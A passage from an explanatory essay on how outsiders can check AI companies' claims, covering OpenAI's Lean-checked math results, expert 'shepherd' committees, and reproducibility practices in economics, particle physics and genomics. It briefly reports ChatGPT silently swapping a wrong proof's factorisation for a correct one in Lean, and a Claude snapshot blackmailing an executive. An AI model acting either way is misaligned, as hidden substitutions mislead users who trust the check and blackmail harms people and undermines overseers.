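They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which factorises *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and treats both factors as never negative. At *x* = 0 this formula gives −1, but *p*(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), which is never negative for such *x*. When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted it. A user who saw only that the check had succeeded might believe that the original proof was sound.

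Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in the Navier–Stokes release. One lemma in OpenAI's paper takes a function *F* on a two-dimensional surface and solves an equation for another function, *N*⁻¹*F*. It then limits how fast the solution can vary. If one wants to control the first *m* derivatives of the solution, the paper needs control of *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*:

‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄

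The closest Lean theorem needs control of *m* + 5 derivatives of *F*, while the paper needs *m* + 4. The difference comes from how the two proofs add up the waves that make up *F*, each with a frequency *k*. Controlling *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* makes the wave at *k* shrink like |*k*| to the power −(*m* + 4). Taking *m* derivatives of the solution multiplies it by |*k*|*ᵐ*, and solving the equation can add one more factor of |*k*|, which leaves a power of −3. In two dimensions, such a sum is finite if the power is below −2, so the paper's argument works. The Lean proof uses one more derivative and gets −4, which also works but proves a weaker statement. Elsewhere, the Lean code bounds the effect of pressure with a different formula and a substantially different argument.

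None of this means the theorem is false, and the three mathematicians say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That may well be true, but then the written proof needs the same refereeing as any other paper. It is also the proof mathematicians would learn from, since few people can get ideas out of Lean code.

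Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can reliably resolve the ambiguities in every possible mathematical text, a harder task than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. People can still compare one paper with one Lean file, as these three did, but they cannot assume that a machine will always make the comparison correctly.

### What only OpenAI knows

A mathematical proof doesn't help readers check OpenAI's claims about its model. The company said that most results came from one fixed procedure, which used about as much computing on average as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. It published summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 of the 372 families and disclosed that the model had tried roughly 4,000 problems. If each family settled one problem, the model succeeded about 9% of the time, though families and problems may not correspond one to one.

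| Claim | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|
| The theorem is true | The Lean file, and a person who understands the statement |
| The written proof is correct | A mathematician with the time to read it |
| The model found the proof from a single prompt | The model, or a complete record of the run |
| The average result took three hours' worth of Pro computing | OpenAI's records |
| The model tried about 4,000 problems | OpenAI's records |
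| The model did not draw on other people's unpublished work | The training data and the records |

In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating claims about single prompts as unverified until people can repeat them on a released model. Even with a released model, a failure to find a proof again would prove little unless outsiders could run the model many times, because its output varies. They could also estimate its success rate on new problems, which would probably be more useful than repeating the old ones.

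The last row of the table concerns a dispute over who had an idea first, which even a perfect Lean proof cannot settle. In September Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related fluid problems with a mathematician at Anthropic, said that OpenAI's effort had built on their work before it was public. He also accused the company of pressing him not to credit his collaborator, according to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*.

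How a result was found matters a great deal to anyone judging how capable the model is and to young researchers deciding which problems are still worth several years of work, but less to a mathematician who only wants to use the theorem.

### The shepherds

The mathematicians who pressed OpenAI for more had little power over it. The company had approached some of them about forming an advisory board, but they set up an independent one instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine unpaid members include Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. AGMAI says it can advise companies but has no power to make decisions.

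The group consulted more than 600 people and published its recommendations on 29 September. It asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. If they continued, they should publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing involved, and not use the results as marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. A week later OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company cited the group's advice, but it did not name the model or publish the prompts and computing used for each problem. It argued that it needed to keep testing internal models on mathematics to develop them.

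The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, took this as a rejection of the group's main request. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the association urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The association also complained that companies with private models could leave the rest of the field behind. That complaint comes from AGMAI's recommendations, so it was not limited to people who reject AI.

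On 26 October OpenAI tried something new and recruited outside experts as "shepherds", who would organise groups to study and explain its results. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, the company used three arrangements at once:

- It simply published a mathematical proof about how waves spread.
- It published a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how hard certain problems are for computers, and asked a group of computer scientists to write explanations. The group included the people who had proposed the hypothesis.
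- It gave its results in physics to a committee of five and let them decide when to release anything.

The physics results concerned Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside atoms. One Millennium Prize is for proving that the theory exists in a rigorous sense and has a "mass gap", meaning its lightest particle has some mass. OpenAI said it had proved that the theory exists. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics* lists the committee members as David Gross, Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. They kept the 1,147-page proof private because they first wanted to be convinced that it was correct.

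Careful authors normally do that, but they also wait to announce the result. OpenAI had announced its result without giving critics anything to examine. Peter Woit of Columbia University, a longtime critic of hype in physics, quoted the announcement in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) and could not work out from it exactly what the company had proved. AGMAI called for immediate release. The model had finished the written proof on 9 September and the Lean version on 16 October, so the company had already held them for weeks.

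On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied and published the Lean code, about a million lines. It had checked that the code matched the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, but it withheld the written proof, which its members said they "do not claim to fully understand". With the code public, there was little left to protect. Within hours, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into readable documents, as Woit reported in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*.

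Releasing the code let outsiders argue about what OpenAI had shown. Woit argued that OpenAI had given only a weak form of existence proof, which is insufficient under Jaffe and Witten's official description of the prize problem unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory. The committee, which included Jaffe, judged that the model had solved the existence part of the problem, and Witten called the proof a very important milestone. Lean cannot settle the dispute, which is about whether the formal statement is the right one. Woit could not have made his case in October, when only five people outside OpenAI had the statement.

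Later in November the physicists released everything in response to what they called "a good deal of controversy". In a statement that Woit quotes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, they said they had felt responsible for checking an unsolicited claim carefully before distributing it, and compared this to the screening that preprint servers do. A reader of the blog answered that the servers do not post a paper's title and summary while withholding the paper. Woit remains scathing about the contents, and his language is much harsher than most of his colleagues'. But his point about timing seems right, because the press could repeat the claim for weeks before anyone could test it.

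An expert committee is useful when a result is dangerous or too badly written for most people to check alone. Nobody raised safety concerns about Yang–Mills theory. The computer scientists showed that a proof can be open to everyone while a chosen group explains it.

Mathematicians wanted understanding as well as truth, but they could press for it only by criticizing and refusing to cooperate. This had some effect. OpenAI, which had said nothing about failed attempts in August, gave a number for them in October, and the committee of physicists released the Yang–Mills proof after a month of complaints. But OpenAI has not met AGMAI's first request, which was to stop testing hard problems on private models.

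### Where an interpretability claim fits

Claims about Claude's internals are least like these mathematical results. Anthropic cannot attach a file that proves the "desperate" vector causes blackmail, because this is a fact about one physical system and has to be measured. But there is a close parallel to the problem with Lean translations, since an intervention can change Claude's behaviour as predicted even if the researchers' explanation of why is wrong, just as a true theorem can come with a faulty written proof.

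Structural biology is a closer comparison, since a structure is also a measurement of something outsiders may not have in their own labs. Its deposit rule would apply in part. Anthropic could deposit the activations it recorded for its 205,200 stories and for the neutral dialogues, and anyone could then recompute the emotion vectors and check whether the order of the steps explains the arousal result. Deposited activations could not be used to test interventions, though, because they don't show how the model would respond to a change. Researchers outside Anthropic also cannot make another copy of Claude to repeat the measurements, whereas a chemist who doubts a structure can grow another crystal of the same protein.

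The mammography dispute is the closest match to interpretability research on closed models. Google reported measurements from a closed model and described the method in words, but withheld the code for safety and commercial reasons, so outsiders could only build something similar. A closed detector was still acceptable in medicine because the main question was whether patients did better, which can be tested in a trial without examining the model's internals. Interpretability researchers make claims about those internals, so a trial could test whether an alarm built on the "desperate" vector catches cheating, but not whether the vector means desperation. Google's detector also had to satisfy a regulator before hospitals could use it, whereas Anthropic can sell Claude without anyone confirming its account of how Claude works.

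## How economics, particle physics and genomics handle data outsiders lack

Readers who doubt a paper on French customs records have much the same problem as readers who doubt a paper on Claude, because most of them aren't allowed to see the evidence. Economics journals now arrange for someone with access to the data to check the results. Particle physicists built two detectors so that each could check the other's findings. The public laboratories that sequenced the human genome released their data within a day, while a company competing with them restricted access to its own.

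### What economists must supply

The American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes the *American Economic Review* and several other journals, has had a data-sharing policy since 2005. In 2018 it appointed Lars Vilhuber of Cornell University as its first data editor, and since 2019 his team has run authors' code before their papers appear.

Under the AEA's current *Data and Code Availability Policy*, from February 2026, authors deposit their materials in a public archive before the journal accepts the paper. They must supply the raw data, every program that turns the data into published results, and a README file explaining how to run the programs, what software they need and how long they take. Vilhuber's team follows the instructions and compares the output with the paper.

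Authors don't have to publish confidential data, but they must still publish their code, including the programs that clean the data. They must keep the data for at least five years and help people who try to repeat the work. They must also explain how an independent researcher could get access, how much it would cost and how long it would take. Offering the data "upon request" is generally not enough if the authors decide who gets them.

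In its answers to authors' questions, the AEA recommends that authors make two archives, a public one with the code and shareable data and a private one with the confidential data. It also advises them to then unpack both into an empty folder to check that nothing is missing. For the emotion paper, the public archive would contain the code, prompts and stories, and the private one the Claude snapshot that blackmailed the executive.

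The data editor also tries to get access himself. Vilhuber (2023), in *Reproducibility and Transparency versus Privacy and Confidentiality*, reports that in 2021 his team signed confidentiality or data use agreements for 48 manuscripts. eBay once let the team use its transaction records. Other attempts failed for mundane reasons. Vilhuber could use some Swedish prison records only while physically in Europe, and a wave of Covid prevented his trip. His university and the owners of a German household survey could not agree on legal terms for more than a year.

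When the team cannot get access to the data, it may ask someone who has access to rerun the analysis. Under the AEA's *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications*, this person must not have worked on the project and must declare any conflict of interest. They get the code from the data editor, work only from the README, and report any contact with the author. This prevents authors from privately explaining a step they forgot to write down.

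Vilhuber compares this effect to the threat of entry in economics, where a monopolist behaves better if a competitor could enter the market. Authors have a reason to be careful if somebody else could run their code on the same data. He hypothesizes that one independent person may be enough.

### How cascad reruns a paper

A French nonprofit called cascad specialises in this kind of checking. It works with CASD, a secure data centre that gives researchers access to confidential records from French ministries and the national statistics institute. CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* and Pérignon's *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility* describe the procedure. Pérignon co-founded cascad, so he is not a neutral judge of its value.

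1. The author sends cascad the paper, the code and a README that lists the datasets and software.
2. The authority responsible for the data, usually France's committee on statistical confidentiality, gives permission. It has already accredited the cascad employee who will do the check.
3. CASD sets up a virtual machine, a sealed computing environment separate from the one the author used. It holds the code and a copy of the same raw data, and the reviewer can use it only during the check.
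4. The reviewer recreates the author's software setup, down to the versions, and runs the code from start to finish.
5. The reviewer compares each number in the tables and each curve in the figures with the paper, and lists any discrepancies.
6. An author who asked for the check gets a certificate if the results match. If a journal asked for it, the report goes to the journal's data editor, who decides whether the paper passes.

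CASD then seals and archives the environment, according to *Increasing Trust in Research with Third-Party Reproducibility Certification*. The check should take no more than four weeks. Cascad charges €500. CASD provides the computing environment free for each project's first certification and charges €2,000 after that. CASD reports more than 30 certifications so far. Cascad has also done about 80 checks for the AEA and Britain's Royal Economic Society, many with data that the authors could share.

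The service suits a field where many journals need access to the same restricted data. Pérignon cites a count of 134 articles, published in 91 journals, that used CASD's data. Without cascad, each journal would have had to get its own staff accredited.

One check was more useful than planned because it tested whether the findings survived a small change in the data as well as whether the code worked. The customs paper used records that its author had obtained privately from the French customs agency, and by the time cascad ran his code, CASD had a slightly different extract. He reported the outcome of the check in an appendix.

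### How often results come out again

For *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, a team led by Brodeur (2026) reran the analyses in 110 articles, 79 of them in economics, published in 2022 and 2023 by 12 leading journals that all required authors to share data and code. The team reproduced the published results 85% of the time. In the other cases, materials were missing, or the code failed or gave different numbers.

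The researchers then made other reasonable choices with the same data, such as dropping outliers or measuring a variable differently. After these changes, 72% of the statistically significant estimates remained significant and kept the same sign. More experienced checkers found fewer robust results, so the true rate may be lower. Someone who only reruns the code would miss most of these weaknesses, and a cascad-style check of the J-space would have the same limit.

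These journals are unusually strict. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, took 600 papers from 62 journals, published between 2009 and 2018, and could get the authors' data for only 24%. Of the 143 papers they tested, 74% reproduced at least approximately, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*. The accepted manuscript, whose totals differ slightly from the published ones, breaks the results down by what the checkers had to work with:

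| What the checkers had | Exact match | At least an approximate match |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 75% | 88% |
| The authors' data only | 43% | 73% |
| Neither, but the original sources of the data | 11% | 38% |

An approximate match means the results came within 15% of the published ones. Researchers who shared their code may also have worked more carefully, so the table probably overstates how much the code itself helps. Still, checkers who had to rebuild both the dataset and the code failed more often than they succeeded, even when they started from the same sources. The outsiders who rebuilt the emotion vectors also had to rebuild both, and they had to use a different model.

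Neither project measures how reliable papers with confidential data are. Brodeur's sample favours public data, and Miske and colleagues counted restricted data as unavailable.

### A certified rerun on Claude's weights

An AI company could use cascad's procedure almost unchanged. For the blackmail experiment, Anthropic would archive the model snapshot, the code and the prompts. The weights would stay on the company's servers, where an accredited reviewer would get temporary access to a sealed machine, run the code with and without the "desperate" vector, and publish a comparison of the results with those in the paper.

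The reviewer could not expect identical numbers, because a language model's output varies from run to run. If the true blackmail rate is *p* and the reviewer does *n* runs, the measured rate will usually fall within

*p* ± 1.96 √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

If *p* is 22%, any result from 14% to 30% in 100 runs would be consistent with the paper. Narrowing the margin to two percentage points either way would take about 1,650 runs. The company and the reviewer would need to agree on the number of runs and the tolerance beforehand, or they could argue about whether 29% was a match.

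TRACE's *Transparency Certified* proposes certifying the original run so that nobody has to repeat it. The sealed hardware that OpenMined tested could produce the kind of record this requires. Certification would prove that the numbers came from the stated code and model, but it would not let a reviewer try a new prompt or notice that the code does something odd.

The snapshot must also be kept until somebody checks it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases to the public for as long as the company exists, which goes well beyond the AEA's five years. But the blackmail result came from an unreleased snapshot, so the promise may not cover the model a reviewer would need.

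The analogy fails because Anthropic controls access to the data it writes about. The customs paper's author did not own the records, and the agencies that did had no stake in his conclusions. Anthropic is both author and owner, an arrangement the AEA considers unacceptable when authors offer data on request. Vilhuber notes that journals and funders can push researchers to share but have "little hold on private companies". eBay did give his team access, but for a paper whose authors wanted to publish in an economics journal. Anthropic can publish on its own website without satisfying any data editor.

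Payment is a smaller problem. The AEA pays for its checks, but is likely to cut the budget. Undergraduates do almost all of the checks after about 20 hours' training, and the AEA Data Editor counts 201 students who have worked on about 2,791 manuscripts. Pérignon cites an estimate that 12 leading journals could reduce the cost per paper from $763 to $330 by sharing one team. He thinks authors should pay for voluntary checks, and journals and research funders should pay for compulsory ones.

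Checking a closed model would cost more because it would need engineers who can learn a company's internal software, but the companies could easily afford it. They could pay into a common fund that assigns reviewers, so that no reviewer depends on the goodwill of the company being reviewed.

### Two detectors and one particle

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is too expensive to duplicate, so its designers planned for two large general-purpose detectors on the same ring, ATLAS and CMS. A separate collaboration of about 3,000 scientists runs each detector. The detectors use different magnets and materials, so a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other. To measure photons, for example, ATLAS uses liquid argon and CMS uses lead tungstate crystals.

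In 2012 both collaborations were looking for the Higgs boson, the last undiscovered particle in the standard theory of particle physics. It decays almost at once, sometimes into two photons, whose energies and directions reveal the mass of whatever produced them. Other processes also make pairs of photons, so the physicists counted pairs at each mass and looked for a bump above a smooth background. If the background predicts *b* pairs in a narrow range and the detector records *s* more than that, the size of the bump is roughly

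significance = *s* / √*b*

If physicists expect 10,000 pairs, chance alone typically moves the count by about 100, so 500 extra pairs would be an excess of five standard deviations, or five sigma. Chance would produce an excess that large in a given place about once in 3.5 million tries. Particle physicists normally require five sigma before they claim a discovery.

On 4 July 2012 the two collaborations announced the discovery of a new particle. In the papers they submitted that month, ATLAS gave its mass as 126.0 gigaelectronvolts (GeV) with a significance of 5.9 sigma, and CMS gave 125.3 GeV with 5.0 sigma. The masses agreed within their margins of error. Each team had combined results from several kinds of decay, and CMS had decided how to select events before looking at that year's data in the region where the particle might appear.

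Each paper had also gone through a long internal review. The physicists who do an analysis first defend it before a working group, then answer questions from a committee of members who took no part in it. Afterwards the whole collaboration can comment on the draft, and nearly everyone signs the paper. The reviewers have the data and can rerun parts of the analysis, which a journal's referees normally cannot do. They also work for well over a hundred universities and institutes, so a young physicist who finds a mistake seldom has the same employer as the person who made it, whereas an AI company's internal reviewers all work for the same company as the researchers they review.

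Agreement between two detectors doesn't guarantee a correct result. In December 2015 both collaborations saw a small surplus of photon pairs near 750 GeV, well short of five sigma. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it before more data made the surplus disappear the following summer.

A second detector is most useful when the first result is wrong. In 2022 the American experiment CDF reported a mass for another particle, the W boson, that was about seven sigma from the theory's prediction. CDF's collider had closed in 2011, so nobody could collect new data with it. ATLAS and CMS measured the W's mass at CERN, and both results agreed with the theory. CDF probably made a mistake, although nobody has publicly identified it.

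### Two developers and two models

The closest equivalent would be for two developers to test the same claim, each on its own model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind could agree in advance on the prompts, the choice of layer and the criteria for success, look for a planned rhyme in Claude and in Gemini, and publish on the same day. Nanda's team did something similar with the J-space on an open model, but decided what counted as a pass after seeing some of the scores.

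Such a test would cost little, since both companies have already paid for their models. But it would use another model, so it would not check the claim about Claude. CMS could contradict ATLAS because both were measuring the same particle. A mistake like CDF's, if it was one, would have gone unnoticed in research on a closed model.

OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to testing the same models in the summer of 2025, when each ran safety tests on the other's models and published the results. They used the ordinary interfaces with some safeguards relaxed, so neither could examine the other's activations. A rival with white-box access would be an excellent critic, but companies are least willing to show their weights to rivals.

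Nobody can order companies to do this. European governments founded CERN under a 1953 convention that requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. Governments also paid for most of both detectors, and neither collaboration sells anything that depends on the other being wrong. An AI company that tests a rival's claim has to consider its own sales and the chance that the rival will retaliate. The risk of retaliation was reportedly why DeepMind held back work on OpenAI's weaknesses.

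### CERN's delayed release

In 2020 CERN and its main experiments agreed to begin releasing data suitable for research about five years after collecting them, and to aim for full release by the time each experiment closes. The delay gives the people who built and calibrated a detector the first chance to use its data. The policy covers processed data, in which software has identified particles from the detector's electronic signals. CERN does not release most of the raw signals, since few outsiders have the computing power or expertise to use them.

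CMS had started releasing data before the policy existed. Anyone can now download its data from 2011 and 2012 and run a simplified version of one of the analyses behind the Higgs discovery. A group outside the collaboration, led by Jesse Thaler at MIT, used CMS data to study how jets of particles form and published the results in 2017.

An AI company could adopt the same rule for weights. Under a five-year delay, Claude 3 Sonnet would not become available until 2029. A one-year delay would be far more useful, and it has a precedent. In August 2025 xAI released the weights of Grok 2, about a year after launching it, though with limits on how others could use them. Researchers may also be more careful when they publish if they know that critics can eventually rerun everything, just as the threat of new competitors can discipline established firms.

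Physicists lose little by releasing old collision data, but a developer that releases old weights shows competitors how it designs models and cannot take the weights back. Collision data also stays relevant longer. The Higgs boson's mass has not changed since 2012, whereas a company will have replaced a five-year-old model several times, and a fault found in it may not matter to today's users. Delayed release would therefore be more useful for testing interpretability methods, such as sparse autoencoders, than for checking a safety claim while people still rely on the model.

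### The Bermuda principles

Genome researchers, by contrast, agreed to make their data public almost as soon as they produced it. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with the aim of reading all three billion letters, or bases, of human DNA. The US government and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, were its largest funders. In February 1996 the project's leaders met in Bermuda and agreed that laboratories should post any assembled stretch of more than 1,000 bases in a public database, preferably within 24 hours. They also agreed that laboratories should publish finished sequences immediately and put everything in the public domain. Earlier American guidelines had given laboratories six months to release their data.

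The rule had practical purposes. Laboratories that were dividing up a genome needed to know what the others had done. People hunting for a disease gene could use a rough sequence at once, and publishing it early made it harder for anybody to patent. The laboratories took a risk, since the first versions contained errors and a competitor could publish an analysis of the data before its producers did.

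The principles had no legal force, but funders enforced them, and a laboratory that withheld its sequence data risked losing its next grant. The US National Institutes of Health made rapid release a condition of its sequencing grants and discouraged grantees from patenting raw sequence. The Wellcome Trust required the same of the laboratory it funded near Cambridge. Both funders also pressed partners abroad to comply, including in Germany, where companies had expected early access to the data.

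### Celera's genome in *Science*

In 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and a maker of sequencing machines founded Celera, a company that promised to finish sequencing the human genome sooner and more cheaply than the public project. It planned to sell subscriptions to its database. The Bermuda rule let Celera download the public project's sequence every day and add it to its own, while the public laboratories could not use Celera's.

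Both groups published in February 2001, the public project in *Nature* and Celera in *Science*. Journals normally required authors to deposit sequences in GenBank, the public database. *Science* let Celera keep the data on its own website instead, on these terms:

- Academics could download up to a million bases a week if they agreed not to redistribute them.
- For more than that, they needed a signed assurance from their institution.
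- Companies could pay for access, or sign an agreement to use the data only for checking the paper.
- *Science* kept a copy in escrow, in case Celera changed its mind about access.

Many biologists protested, and the leaders of the public project sent their own paper to *Nature*. The terms did let outsiders check the work. In 2002 three of the public project's leaders, Robert Waterston, Eric Lander and John Sulston, argued that Celera's genome was not an independent success because its assembly relied heavily on public data. Celera's scientists disputed this in the journal that had published the criticism. Both sides' data were available, so anyone could follow the argument.

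But data-access terms that let outsiders check results can still hinder later work. The economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera sequenced first with genes that were public from the start. In a 2013 paper, she estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development on its genes by 20–30%, even though the public project had sequenced all of them by 2003. In a later study with Bhaven Sampat, she found that patents on human genes had no sizeable effect on later work, so Celera's control of the data itself may have discouraged work on its genes.

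After the controversy, a committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2003 that authors must give readers whatever they need to verify and build on a paper's claims, with no exemption for companies. Celera's subscription business did poorly, and in 2005 the company gave its sequence to GenBank.

The Bermuda rule would require the developer of a closed model to publish each new checkpoint within a day, which no commercial developer would accept. A public funder could demand something similar for the models it pays for. Swiss public institutions released the weights, training code and data recipe of Apertus, one of the models that van der Ben and colleagues used. But Apertus is far behind Claude, whereas the Human Genome Project could match its commercial rival, Celera. Public funders have not been willing to spend what the most capable models cost.

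Celera's terms are more realistic. Under similar terms, Anthropic would let academics run a limited number of interventions each week on the model studied in a published paper, if they promised not to try to copy it, and an independent body would hold the weights in escrow. Celera made even those concessions only because it wanted the prestige of publishing in *Science*. Its secrecy was also limited because the public project could sequence human DNA for itself, and did so within about two years, whereas no public project could rebuild Claude that way.
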